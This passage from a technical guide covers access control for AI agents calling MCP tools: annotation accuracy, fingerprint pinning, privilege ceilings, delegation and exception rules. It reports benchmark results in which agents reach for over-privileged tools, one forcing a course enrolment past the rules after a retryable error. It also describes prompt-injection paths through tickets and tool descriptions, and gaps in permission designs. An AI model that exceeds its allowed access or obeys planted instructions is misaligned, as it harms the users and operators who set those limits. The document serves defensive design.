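These classifiers mostly read text that the provider wrote. PolicyLayer, a company that has classified more than 18,000 MCP tools, works from their names, descriptions and input schemas. These are all self-reported, although the company presents its catalogue as verification that goes beyond self-reported annotations. A provider who lies in the annotation can also lie in the description. Even an honest description can stop matching the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) therefore advises developers to update the two together and clients not to trust a tool's description by default.

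Models do better when they can read the code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models from different companies inspect the source of 366 tools and decide whether each was destructive. The models agreed on 89%, and a third model settled the rest. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In all five disagreements, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, which is the safer kind of error. Yao, Yang and colleagues also told the models to ignore any instructions inside the code, because a classifier that reads untrusted text is open to prompt injection.

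| Source of the label | Who can be wrong or lie | A tool with no label | A tool that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider, by mistake or on purpose | Gets the cautious defaults, if the client follows them | Keeps its old hints unless the provider updates them |
| Deploying organisation | A reviewer who misjudges the code or is in a hurry | Stays blocked until someone reviews it, if the policy is strict | Keeps its old label unless the system detects the change |
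| Automatic derivation | Whoever built the service or declared the effects | Is rare, because every request has a method | Gets a new label without anyone looking at it |
| Model or third party | The classifier, or a provider who misleads it | Waits for the next classification | Keeps its old label until the next classification |

A sensible approach is for the deploying organisation to decide each tool's class and treat labels from other sources as advice. If any source rates a tool as riskier than the organisation does, the system can raise the tool's class immediately. Only a person who has reviewed the tool should be able to lower the class.

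### How many tools have annotations, and are they accurate?

Trofimov and Novikov ran the largest count. In July 2026 they requested the tool list from all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry, without calling any tool. The 4,838 servers that returned at least one tool listed 98,291 in total, and 74.0% of those tools had at least one hint. But one publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools and had set all four hints on every one, apparently from a template. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint fell to 52.8%.

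In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers that run on the user's own computer and tried to start each one once. Only 195 started. Of the 194 that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Annotation was more common in a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, which is a reason to distrust figures based on popular servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found a much lower share of annotated tools in another collection.

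| Sample | Tools | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, all remote servers that responded | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar, random local servers that started | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The samples differ too much to combine into one rate, but a company that connects a typical server may well find no annotations. Afsar's results also suggest that servers tend to annotate either all of their tools or none, so a company that has to add labels will usually have to label every tool on the server.

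Many existing annotations carry little information. Trofimov and Novikov found destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive.

Accuracy is much harder to measure, and no study appears to have compared tools' annotations with what the tools actually do across a large sample. The closest is by Yao and colleagues, who took 1,000 code repositories from the registry, flagged tools that might be destructive, and paired the 269 that turned out to be destructive with the default settings of 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairings, the call would run without anyone's approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was annotated read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining calls would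 still run because the tools wrongly carried one of those annotations. The 5.4% rises to at least 10.6% when the analysis includes destructive tools that the first search missed and covers a wider set of 41 applications and developer kits.

So perhaps one destructive tool in ten has a falsely reassuring hint, but this figure overstates how often providers break the rules. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, while MCP's definition covers only deleting and overwriting. A provider who marks post_reply as non-destructive is following MCP's definition, but the study would still count the hint as falsely reassuring. The result for the company is the same whether the provider made a mistake or followed MCP's narrower definition.

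With so many tools unlabelled, applications that followed the cautious defaults would often prompt users needlessly. Among tools that the search had flagged but that were not destructive, the share of combinations in which an application asked the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The easiest way to reduce these prompts would be for honest providers to annotate their harmless tools.

### Pinning a label to a reviewed version

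A label describes a tool as it was when someone reviewed it, and the tool may change afterward. MCP servers can notify clients that their tool list has changed, and the July 2026 version of MCP also requires servers to specify how long clients may treat each list as fresh. These features help a client get the current list, but nobody has reviewed the new entries.

Pinning ties the label to a fixed version. When the reviewer approves a tool, the system stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name, description, parameters and annotations:

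```
tool:         search_customers
server:       crm-tools, version 2.3.1
fingerprint:  8f1c...
class:        read
reviewed:     14 October 2026
```

Whenever the client receives the catalogue, it computes the fingerprint again. Suppose the next release of search_customers has an extra parameter, send_to, for an address to which the tool emails the results. The name is unchanged and the provider may have left readOnlyHint as true, but the fingerprint no longer matches. The system then treats the tool as unlabelled, and therefore as dangerous, until someone reviews it. A corrected spelling mistake in the description triggers the same review. Leaving the description out of the fingerprint would avoid this, but the model reads the description, so an attacker could plant instructions there without triggering a review.

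It is unclear how much reviewing this will cause. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in that time, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Tool definitions may change more often than registry descriptions, but the pattern suggests that a few servers will cause most of the work.

The fingerprint covers the tool's definition but not its code. If the program runs on the company's own computers, the company can also fix the exact version of the package. If it runs on a remote server, the provider can replace the code at any time without changing the definition, and the client can't tell. Afsar found that the share of registered servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between mid-July and late August 2026. For these servers, pinning detects honest updates that change the definition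 and attackers careless enough to change it, but the company has to trust the provider not to make harmful changes to the code alone.

### How Codex uses the hints

Few applications act on the hints by default. Yao and colleagues traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source applications and developer kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, based its decision on the full set of hints. VS Code, a code editor, normally asks before each call but skips the prompt for tools marked read-only.

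OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex always requires approval to call a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only. Yao and colleagues worked out the rest of the rule from the source code. Codex asks for approval unless the tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or is marked non-destructive and closed-world. When they tested Codex with a tool that deletes notes, it showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server if a person was present, and refused to make the call if no one was.

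This rule works fairly well for the support company's tools, as annotated in the earlier table. Codex runs get_ticket and search_customers without a prompt and asks before running the other six, including export_customers, which is open-world because it sends a file outside. But Codex also runs two of the harder cases without asking. It runs fetch_page because that tool is read-only, and it runs a tool that adds a user to an administrators' group because that tool is non-destructive and closed-world.

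Users can adjust the rule. Codex version 0.144.0, released on 9 July 2026, added a "writes" mode for connected apps, which lets read-only tools run and asks before writes. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a single line in the settings file that makes this the default for all connected apps. The mode would hold the call that adds an administrator, because that tool is not read-only, but it would still let fetch_page run. Codex's *Configuration* page also describes approval settings for individual tools, which a company can use to override the provider's hints where they are wrong.

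## How does a ceiling limit what an agent can call?

A class label has no effect until a rule compares it with a limit. Before building such a rule, the support company could simply instruct its agents to use the least powerful tool that will do the job. Often more than one tool will work. For instance, search_customers and run_sql can both find a customer's phone number, but only run_sql can erase the table that holds it.

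### Do agents choose the weaker tool?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ToolPrivBench to measure this. It has 544 invented scenarios in eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario gives the agent a user's request and six tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. A high-privilege tool goes further than the request requires. It may use administrator rights, skip a safety check, affect more people, expose more data, or make a lasting change where a temporary one would do. Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a high-privilege one. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers discarded scenarios that failed a second check.

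The agent gets up to five turns. The first call to each low-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and the second call succeeds. High-privilege tools work the first time. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest at 2.6%, or 14 scenarios. The table compares these two models with GPT-5.2, grouped by what made the high-privilege tools excessive.

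| What the high-privilege tools do | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use administrator rights | 83.5% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Skip a safety check | 87.1% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Expose more data | 54.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Make a lasting change | 49.5% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Affect more people or systems | 37.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 9.7% | 2.6% |

Errors led to most of GPT-5.2's high-privilege tool choices. It chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. In one scenario, a user asked a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that its gateway was briefly unreachable, with a request to retry. The agent instead called an administrator's tool that forces the entry and skips the enrolment rules.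 A support agent that holds run_sql could similarly turn to it after search_customers times out.

Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. General safety training did little to reduce over-privileged use. A method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

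The second, simpler remedy was a paragraph in the system prompt instructing the agent to prefer tools with the fewest permissions, and to retry or try another tool at the same level before moving up. This lowered the rates, but it helped less once the low-privilege tools started to fail.

Training aimed at this habit worked better. The models first learned from examples of good choices and then practised in a simulator, which gave a reward of 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools and -1 for moving up to higher-privilege tools too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B dropped from 64.9% to 27.0%, and two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, with little loss on general tests. However, in both the simulator and the test, the first call failed and the second succeeded, so some of the gain may come from learning to retry once. A company that rents its model from a provider may also be unable to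 retrain it.

All of these rates come from a simulation in which weak tools always fail first and powerful ones always work, which probably encourages agents to switch to powerful tools more than most real systems would. Newer models may also do better. On the other hand, nobody was attacking these agents, and a model's preference for weaker tools is only a tendency, which a planted instruction can override.

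A ceiling takes the choice away from the model. If the enrolment agent's ceiling is below admin, the forced entry fails however the model reasons about the error. A ceiling can block the more powerful of two tools and allow the other only if the more powerful one has a higher class. A tool that changes a setting until midnight and a tool that changes it permanently are both write tools, so a ceiling can't allow the first and block the second. For GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, lasting changes were the most common kind of excess.

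### The lowest ceiling wins

A ceiling is the most that an agent, user or session may ever do, where a session is one continuous piece of work with an agent. Several people may have reason to set one. The security team can set a ceiling for the whole organisation and for each MCP server, managers for each employee and agent, and the employee for a single session. With ranked classes, a call passes only if its class is at or below the lowest of these:

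```
rank(tool) <= min(organisation, server, user, agent, session)

read = 1, write = 2, admin = 3
```

Suppose a team leader at the support company, who may change employees' roles, opens a session with the support agent.

| Ceiling for | Highest class | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | admin | 3 |
| Server | admin | 3 |
| User (team leader) | admin | 3 |
| Support agent | write | 2 |
| Session | write | 2 |

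The minimum is 2, so a call to issue_refund (rank 2) passes and a call to set_user_role (rank 3) fails, even though the team leader could change the role by hand. If the team leader had opened a read-only session, the minimum would be 1, and only calls to get_ticket and search_customers would pass. The three dangerous tools have no rank, so calls to them fail at every level unless someone allows those tools by name.

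Under this rule, anyone who sets a ceiling can tighten the limit, but nobody can loosen someone else's. The security team can therefore set the organisation's ceiling and leave the others to people who know the work better. The drawback is that any of the five ceilings may cause a refusal, so the system should log which one did.

Ranks stop working when two agents need different kinds of access rather than different amounts. Suppose the managers want charts in the weekly summary, so the company gives the reporting agent a tool that runs code in a sandbox, on a copy of the complaints data and without a network connection. The tool gets its own class, isolated code. The reporting agent now needs the read and isolated code classes, while the support agent needs read and write.

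As with dangerous and admin, ranking isolated code above or below write would give one of the agents a class it doesn't need. The company can avoid this by listing the permitted classes in each ceiling and allowing only those that appear in every list, which is the intersection of the sets:

```
permitted = organisation ∩ server ∩ user ∩ agent ∩ session
```

| Ceiling for | Permitted classes |
|---|---|
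| Organisation | read, write, admin, isolated code |
| Server | read, write, admin, isolated code |
| User (manager) | read, write, admin, isolated code |
| Reporting agent | read, isolated code |
| Session | read, write, isolated code |
| Intersection | read, isolated code |

The reporting agent can run its charting code but can't change a role or send a reply, although the manager may do both. Four classes can form 16 sets, while a single ranking allows only five limits, including one that permits nothing. Ranks are easier to read and are good enough as long as the agents can be ordered so that each one needs every class the previous one needs. In those cases the two rules permit the same calls, so a company can start with ranks and switch to sets later.

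The ceiling doesn't isolate the sandbox. If code in the sandbox could reach the live database, the reporting agent could change roles by writing its own SQL, even though its ceiling excludes admin. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes tying isolation to the ceiling. An agent with a code-running role would always work inside a container, a disposable environment cut off from the host computer, while an agent that only reads reports could run outside one.

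A policy format also has to define what a missing ceiling means. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents and checks their operations against a ceiling for the task. If the field for permitted outside effects is missing, the ceiling sets no limit on them, but if the field contains an empty list, the ceiling forbids them all. In an older version of the format, an empty list meant no limit. Someone who confuses the two versions could remove the limit while trying to forbid all outside effects. The support company could avoid this by refusing to start any agent without an explicit ceiling.

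### A ceiling grants nothing

A call must be within both the agent's ceiling and its grants, which are the permissions someone has given it. The support agent's ceiling of write therefore does not let it call issue_refund without a grant.

AWS separates the ceiling from the grant with a feature called a permissions boundary. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of an employee, Shirley, whose boundary covers file storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Her only grant lets her create user accounts in a fourth service. The boundary and the grant don't overlap, so Shirley can do nothing. An administrator could fix this by granting her permissions inside the boundary or by widening the boundary to cover the grant.

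*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the part of a user's authority that the user delegates under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. A person's approval of a single call either confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Zhang's Agent libOS is stricter, and approval there can't replace a missing grant. If the support agent has no grant for delete_customer, it can't make the call even if an employee clicks "approve". This protects against hasty clicks, but someone has to add a grant before the agent can do anything new.

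Keeping ceilings separate from grants lets different people control them. In AWS's longer example, an administrator wants to let a colleague create user accounts, but not powerful ones. She requires every new account to carry a boundary she wrote, and she denies her colleague the right to edit or remove it. He forgets the boundary on his first attempt, and AWS rejects the request. On his second attempt, he attaches it and grants the new user full control of the identity service. Because of the boundary, the new user can change his own password there but can't create other accounts.

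The support company could work the same way. Team leaders would write the grants for their own agents, and only the security team could change the ceilings. A careless grant of delete_customer to the support agent would then have no effect. However, the agents must not be able to change the ceilings. If the company kept them in the database that run_sql can modify, an agent with that tool could raise its own ceiling.

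AWS's boundaries also have a gap, because a permission can come from a policy on the resource instead of a policy on the person. If the policy on a stored password lets a particular user read it, that user can do so even if the boundary never mentions the password service. To prevent this, the boundary has to deny the action explicitly. An agent platform could have the same gap if a tool's server kept its own list of agents that may call it, and calls from those agents skipped the ceiling. Checking the ceiling on every call, wherever the permission came from, closes the gap.

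### Acting for a user

An employee and the support agent they use each have their own permissions. The company could allow a call if either of them has permission (the union of their rights) or only if both do (the intersection). Suppose a trainee may read tickets, search for customers and post replies, but not issue refunds. A team leader may do all of that and also issue refunds and change roles. The support agent may use get_ticket, search_customers, post_reply and issue_refund.

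| User | Tools under the union | Tools under the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | get_ticket, search_customers, post_reply, issue_refund | get_ticket, search_customers, post_reply |
| Team leader | get_ticket, search_customers, post_reply, issue_refund, set_user_role | get_ticket, search_customers, post_reply, issue_refund |

Under the union, the trainee can get a refund paid by asking the agent for it. As in Hardy's compiler example, the user can do something through the agent's authority that their own authority doesn't allow. In the team leader's session, the agent gains the user's access to set_user_role, which it never needs, and a customer can try to get the agent to call it by planting an instruction in a ticket. The intersection prevents both problems.

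Microsoft uses the intersection of the application's and the user's permissions when an application acts for a signed-in user. Its *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes an application with permission to update every employee's profile. A person using the application can still update only the profiles they could update anyway. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which defines what an account holder may hand to an automated agent, applies the same limit. The agent may do only what the user is already allowed to do and has authorised it to do.

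The enforcement point needs the user's identity. If every call reaches the customer database through one shared account for the support agent, the trainee's calls look the same as the team leader's. Either the agent's software has to pass the user's identity with each call, or something in front of the database has to check it.

Sometimes an agent runs with no user logged in, as the reporting agent might on a Sunday night. For this case, Microsoft has application permissions, which let an application use its own access. Only administrators and the application's owners can consent to them. No user's ceiling applies, so the agent's own ceiling has to be tight enough by itself.

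The intersection is also wrong when a customer chats with the support agent directly. Customers have no permission to call any of the company's tools, so the intersection would be empty and the agent couldn't call any either. Here the agent acts for the company, and the customer's identity should instead determine whose tickets and orders the agent may access. A class can't express that restriction, because the restriction depends on the values in the call.

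### Passing work to a sub-agent

An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. The support agent might hand a sub-agent forty old tickets and ask which ones mention the same faulty kettle. A safe rule treats the parent's limit as one more set in the intersection:

```
sub-agent's limit = parent's limit ∩ sub-agent's own ceiling
```

The kettle sub-agent needs only get_ticket. If one of the forty tickets contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, the sub-agent cannot issue one. It can still return misleading text to the parent, which can call issue_refund, so delegation reduces the danger from untrusted text but does not remove it.

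*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that every delegating agent pass on only the part of its authority that the subtask requires. Zhang's Agent libOS lets a parent pass on its whole ceiling or a narrower one, but never a wider one. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other restrictions that a delegation can carry, including an expiry time, a condition such as the user's region, and a limit on how many times agents may pass the authority on. That last restriction would suit a company that wants to know which agent did what, because it keeps the chain of responsibility from growing indefinitely.

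In tests of two delegation scenarios, the permission system in *AGENTCAP* (2026) rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. These results, from scenarios built for the purpose, show that the code follows its rules but provide little evidence about attacks that stay within them.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that, for attacks of that kind, narrowing authority at each step can stop a sub-agent from gaining new powers or sending data to a forbidden destination. But a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. For example, a sub-agent at the support company with search_customers and post_reply can send one customer's address to another customer. A monitor that checks only the sub-agent, the tool and the recipient can't distinguish that call from an honest reply.

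Limits also have to reach sub-agents that are already working. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan. If the system copies the parent's limit when the sub-agent starts, and the parent's session later becomes read-only, the sub-agent keeps its write access. Recomputing the intersection at every call avoids this. Zhang deals with a similar problem in saved sessions. When Agent libOS restores an agent from a saved state, it intersects the saved permissions with the current ones, so restoring a session can't bring back withdrawn access.

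Anthropic's Claude Code follows the narrowing rule only in part. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the person who defines a sub-agent can list the tools it may use, the tools it may not use, or both. If the definition has no tool list, the sub-agent inherits nearly every tool available to its parent. Forgetting the list therefore produces a powerful sub-agent, whereas a fail-safe default would produce one that doesn't work.

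Claude Code also has permission modes, which determine what runs without approval. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its sub-agents stay in plan mode even if their definitions specify automatic approval of edits, so delegating work doesn't bypass the review. Sub-agents also inherit permissive modes, including the one that skips nearly all approvals. However, a sub-agent can run in a mode that approves edits automatically while its parent is in the default mode, which asks for approval of edits, or in the mode that refuses any call needing approval. The sub-agent then has more freedom than its parent, although the session's deny rules still apply to both.

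### Ceilings for agents, users and sessions

A company that doesn't want to maintain five ceilings can begin with one or two.

| Ceiling for | Protects against | Leaves open | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Calls outside the agent's job, whoever is using it | Every tool that any of its tasks requires | One setting per agent |
| User | Employees using an agent to exceed their own rights | Broad access in an administrator's sessions | Follows existing staff roles |
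| Session | Calls that the current task doesn't need | Little, if someone sets it correctly | A decision for every session |

The agent's ceiling is the best limit to start with because it rarely changes and works when no user is logged in. It would stop both of the company's agents from calling set_user_role even if an administrator were using them. But like any policy fixed in advance, it has to allow whatever the agent's broadest task requires, so the support agent can pay refunds in every session.

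The user's ceiling takes little extra work, because the company already decides what each employee may do. It is most useful when many people with different rights share one agent. It would be a poor choice as the only ceiling, because the employees with the most access would also run the most powerful agents.

A session ceiling can fit the task much more closely. In one *AGENTCAP* scenario, the system issued only the four permissions the task required instead of all eight, and the agent could still take every legitimate action. In another, which included a prompt injection, the system blocked all three malicious calls and the agent finished its work. All three calls went through when the agent held its full permissions throughout. Each result comes from a single constructed scenario.

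It is hard to decide what a session needs before it starts. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it may discover what it needs only after reading something. The request "Sort out ticket 4812" might require a reply, a refund or neither. If employees have to choose a ceiling each time, many will probably choose the highest one to avoid interruptions. If the model chooses, text that reaches it can influence the choice, so the other ceilings still have to apply.

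A few ready-made modes make the choice easier. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents inside other programs, with three such modes. Read-only mode permits reading and searching. Workspace-write mode also permits controlled changes to a project's files, but requires confirmation for broader commands and blocks destructive ones. Full-access mode permits ordinary operations but keeps some checks on high-risk ones. The support company could start every session in read-only mode and ask the employee to switch to a write mode when the agent first proposes a refund. The system could also lower the ceiling during a session, for instance after the agent reads untrusted text.

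Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an agent following a fixed plan should have only the tool for its current step. An agent that calculates a total and then emails it would not have the email tool during the calculation, so text it reads at that stage couldn't make it send anything. They combine this with a role that limits what the agent may do at any step. If the plan gives a write tool to an agent whose role is to read data, the system refuses the call.

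An agent's tool list works as a ceiling only if a task with its own list can use just the tools that appear on both. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, each agent has a tool list and each task can have one too. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, the task's list overrides the agent's. This narrows the agent's access if the task's list is shorter, but the agent's list isn't a ceiling unless something else prevents a task from naming a tool that the agent lacks. In 2025, Del Rosario and colleagues noted that CrewAI had not yet implemented roles that could set such an upper limit.

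### A server setting that caps every role

Aerocall is a service that connects agents to MCP servers. Its *Access Levels* gives each server in a workspace one of three levels. Full permits every tool, Standard permits everything except destructive tools, and Read-only permits only tools marked as read-only. The level applies equally to owners, administrators and ordinary members, so even an administrator can't call a write tool on a Read-only server.

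Roles can only restrict access further. A person with the viewer role can see the tools within the level but can't call any of them. A workspace can issue tokens, which are credentials that let an agent connect. Each token inherits the server's level and may list fewer tools, but it can't permit more than the level does. In the set formula, the server, the role and the token each supply a set.

The three levels would only partly fit the support company. Read-only suits the reporting agent until it gets its charting tool. Standard would let the support agent send replies and issue refunds while blocking delete_customer, but it excludes only tools flagged as destructive. If the flags followed MCP's definition, export_customers would not be flagged, and the support agent could send the whole customer list to an outside address unless the company disabled that tool separately.

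GitHub's MCP server has a similar cap with only one setting. Its read-only mode takes precedence over any other configuration, according to GitHub's guide, quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026). Hyperleap, whose software lets teams share AI tools, permits an action only if the user's role, the individual tool's settings and the customer's subscription plan all allow it, so the plan can act as another ceiling.

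Aerocall's settings page has a panel that can override the server's level for individual tools, even though Aerocall calls the level a "hard cap". The panel can disable tools that the level permits and re-enable tools that the level blocks. A server set to Read-only may therefore offer a write tool that somebody re-enabled, and an administrator who checks only the level won't see it.

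## How can exceptions be made without undoing the ceiling?

Aerocall's panel allows two changes with very different risks. Disabling a tool only removes a permission, but re-enabling a blocked one adds a permission above the ceiling. After enough of these additions, the ceiling no longer limits anything.

The support company needs both kinds of exception. During a fraud investigation, it may want to stop the support agent from calling issue_refund, even though the agent's write ceiling allows refunds. It also has to erase customers' records when they request it under privacy law, which requires delete_customer, a dangerous tool that the ceiling excludes.

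A company can let almost anyone remove permissions, because the worst result is blocked work, but adding them needs more care. According to Anthropic, when a programmer opens a folder of code that contains its own permission rules, Claude Code immediately applies the rules that refuse a call or require approval. Rules that allow calls take effect only after the programmer agrees to trust the folder, in a dialog that lists those rules.

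### What an exception should record

An exception above the ceiling should be so narrow that its author can foresee every call it permits. Suppose a customer named Maria Lopez asks the company to erase her data:

```
agent:        support agent
tool:         delete_customer
limits:       customer_id = 20417, one call
reason:       privacy request 310
approved by:  head of privacy
expires:      9 December 2026, 17:00
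log entry:    exception 58
```

The exception names the agent and the tool, so it doesn't apply to the reporting agent or to run_sql. The limit on customer_id protects against planted instructions because the agent can erase only a record that the company already meant to erase.

Someone other than the employee who wants the ticket closed should approve each exception. A recorded reason lets a later reviewer check whether the exception is still needed, and an expiry date ends it if nobody reviews it. If the log of each call includes the exception's number, the company can see which exceptions its agents use and delete the rest.

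Existing rule formats leave some of these fields out. Google's *Policy engine* describes rules for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, that can specify a sub-agent, a tool, a pattern for the arguments and a message to show after a refusal, but have no field for an approver or an expiry date. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for software that checks agents' actions, also omits both fields. Each of its rules has a single condition, so a rule can test the tool's name or one of its arguments but not both. The specification requires a log entry for every decision, with the name of the rule that matched, so a company could put the exception's number in the rule's name.

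In Claude Code, a rule that allows an MCP tool covers every call to that tool, whatever values the call contains. A company can add limits with a hook, its own program that runs before each call and can block it. The hook could look up exception 58 and refuse the call if the customer_id doesn't match or the deadline has passed. A hook can't loosen the policy, because Claude Code checks the refusal rules even after a hook has approved a call.

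### When two rules disagree

Suppose the company writes the support agent's ceiling as a refusal and then adds the exception:

```
Ceiling:    refuse the support agent every admin or dangerous tool
Exception:  allow the support agent delete_customer for customer 20417
```

When the agent proposes to erase Lopez's record, both the ceiling and the exception apply. If refusals take priority, the call fails however the exception is worded. If the most specific rule takes priority, the call runs, because the exception covers one tool and one customer while the ceiling covers two whole classes.

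Under numbered priority, the rule with the higher number wins, so a call runs if the ceiling is set at 100 and the exception at 200. Equal numbers are risky. In Microsoft's *Conditional Policies*, a tutorial, a security team's rule refuses send_email and a support team's rule allows it, both with priority 90. The refusal wins only because it comes first in the list, so swapping the two rules would reverse the result. The tutorial also covers a method in which any permission overrides any refusal, which would let the support team cancel a company-wide ban.

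The company could instead write the ceiling as a list of what the agent may do:

```
Ceiling:    allow the support agent read and write tools
            refuse whatever no rule allows
Exception:  allow the support agent delete_customer for customer 20417
```

Without the exception, a call to delete_customer still fails, because nothing on the list covers it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls this an implicit denial, as opposed to an explicit denial by a rule. The exception now works under all three methods, because no rule explicitly denies the call.

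| Method | Ceiling written as a refusal | Ceiling written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal wins | Call fails | Call runs |
| Most specific rule wins | Call runs | Call runs |
| Highest number wins | Call runs only if the exception has the higher number | Call runs |

So where refusals override permissions, the wording of the ceiling determines whether exceptions are possible. The company can explicitly refuse run_sql, which the support agent should never call, and leave delete_customer off the list of allowed tools, so that an exception remains possible. As with any ceiling, only the security team should be able to edit the list.

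The exception also has to fit within the other ceilings. Adding delete_customer to the agent's list has no effect if the organisation's list omits it, and the user's ceiling still stops a trainee from using an exception meant for the privacy staff. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* gives a similar example with limits on cloud accounts. A policy at the top of an organisation and another on a single account both allow a service, but the account can't use it because a policy on the group between them blocks it.

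### Safety against ease of use

Letting refusals win is the safest of the three methods, but people make more mistakes with it. In *More than skin deep*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) had 54 participants do six tasks with access rules and varied only the method for resolving conflicts between them. Accuracy differed significantly in five of the tasks, by as much as 78%. Participants were more accurate when narrower rules overrode broader ones than with the Windows method, which favours refusals. Reeder and colleagues concluded that a better user interface could not fully make up for the difference.

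If refusals override exceptions, someone who misunderstands the system will often write an exception that does nothing, and will find out when the work fails. The more dangerous mistake happens when the most specific rule takes precedence, because a broad refusal can then cover less than its author thinks. For example, if the security team discovered an attack and refused all dangerous tools, agents could still use any tool that an older exception allowed by name.

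A reasonable compromise is to let a specific rule override a general one by the same author, but let a refusal override any other author's permission. Claude Code works similarly for file paths. A rule can block every file whose name ends in ".env", where programmers often store passwords, and a later rule that begins with an exclamation mark can exempt sample.env. The exemption affects only refusals from the same settings source, so a project's settings can't cancel the organisation's refusal.

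In April 2026, Microsoft's developers decided that a team can't override a refusal from a higher level of the organisation (*Parent deny rules are immutable in policy merge*, 2026). A team with a legitimate need has to ask the organisation to change its rule. The developers accepted less flexibility because a team could otherwise cancel a company-wide ban by giving its own rule a higher priority number.

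Microsoft's draft specification shows how hard such a guarantee is to write down. In one of its examples, an organisation refuses delete_resource with priority 200, and a team tries to replace that rule with a permission of the same name and priority 300. The software drops the team's rule. However, the specification's steps for merging policies compare only rules with the same name. They would keep the team's rule if it had a different name, and at priority 300 it would match before the refusal. This contradicts the specification's principle that a refusal from any source blocks the action, so the outcome depends on the implementation. A team's file can also contain the line "inherit: false", which excludes every policy above it, including refusals. A company using this design should restrict who can write the files and test both cases.

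Gemini CLI keeps numbered priority but prevents users from overriding administrators. It divides a rule's number by 1,000 and adds it to the number of its author's tier, which is 4 for users and 5 for administrators. A user's rule with the top number, 999, scores 4.999 and loses to an administrator's rule with the number 0, which scores 5.000. The drawback is that an administrator's permission also overrides a user's refusal, so a cautious employee can't block a call the administrator has allowed. In Claude Code the employee can, because a refusal at any level blocks the call.

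### The same two rules in Claude Code and Docker Agent

Many systems have a third answer besides allowing and refusing, which is to ask a person. A programmer who uses git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, might want an agent to run git commands freely but ask before "git push", which sends changes to a shared server:

```
allow:  git *
ask:    git push *
```

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A push matches the ask rule, so the programmer gets a prompt. Docker Agent, Docker's software for running agents, also starts with deny rules but checks allow rules before ask rules, so a push matches "git *" and runs without a prompt. Docker's *Permissions* page warns about this and advises narrowing the allow rule, for instance to "git status" and "git log".

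The difference reverses when the broad rule is "ask" and the narrow rule is "allow". The table applies when both programs run in their ordinary interactive modes.

| Rules | Command | Claude Code | Docker Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow git, ask before git push | git status | Runs | Runs |
| Allow git, ask before git push | git push | Asks | Runs |
| Ask before git, allow git status | git status | Asks | Runs |
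| Ask before git, allow git status | git push | Asks | Asks |

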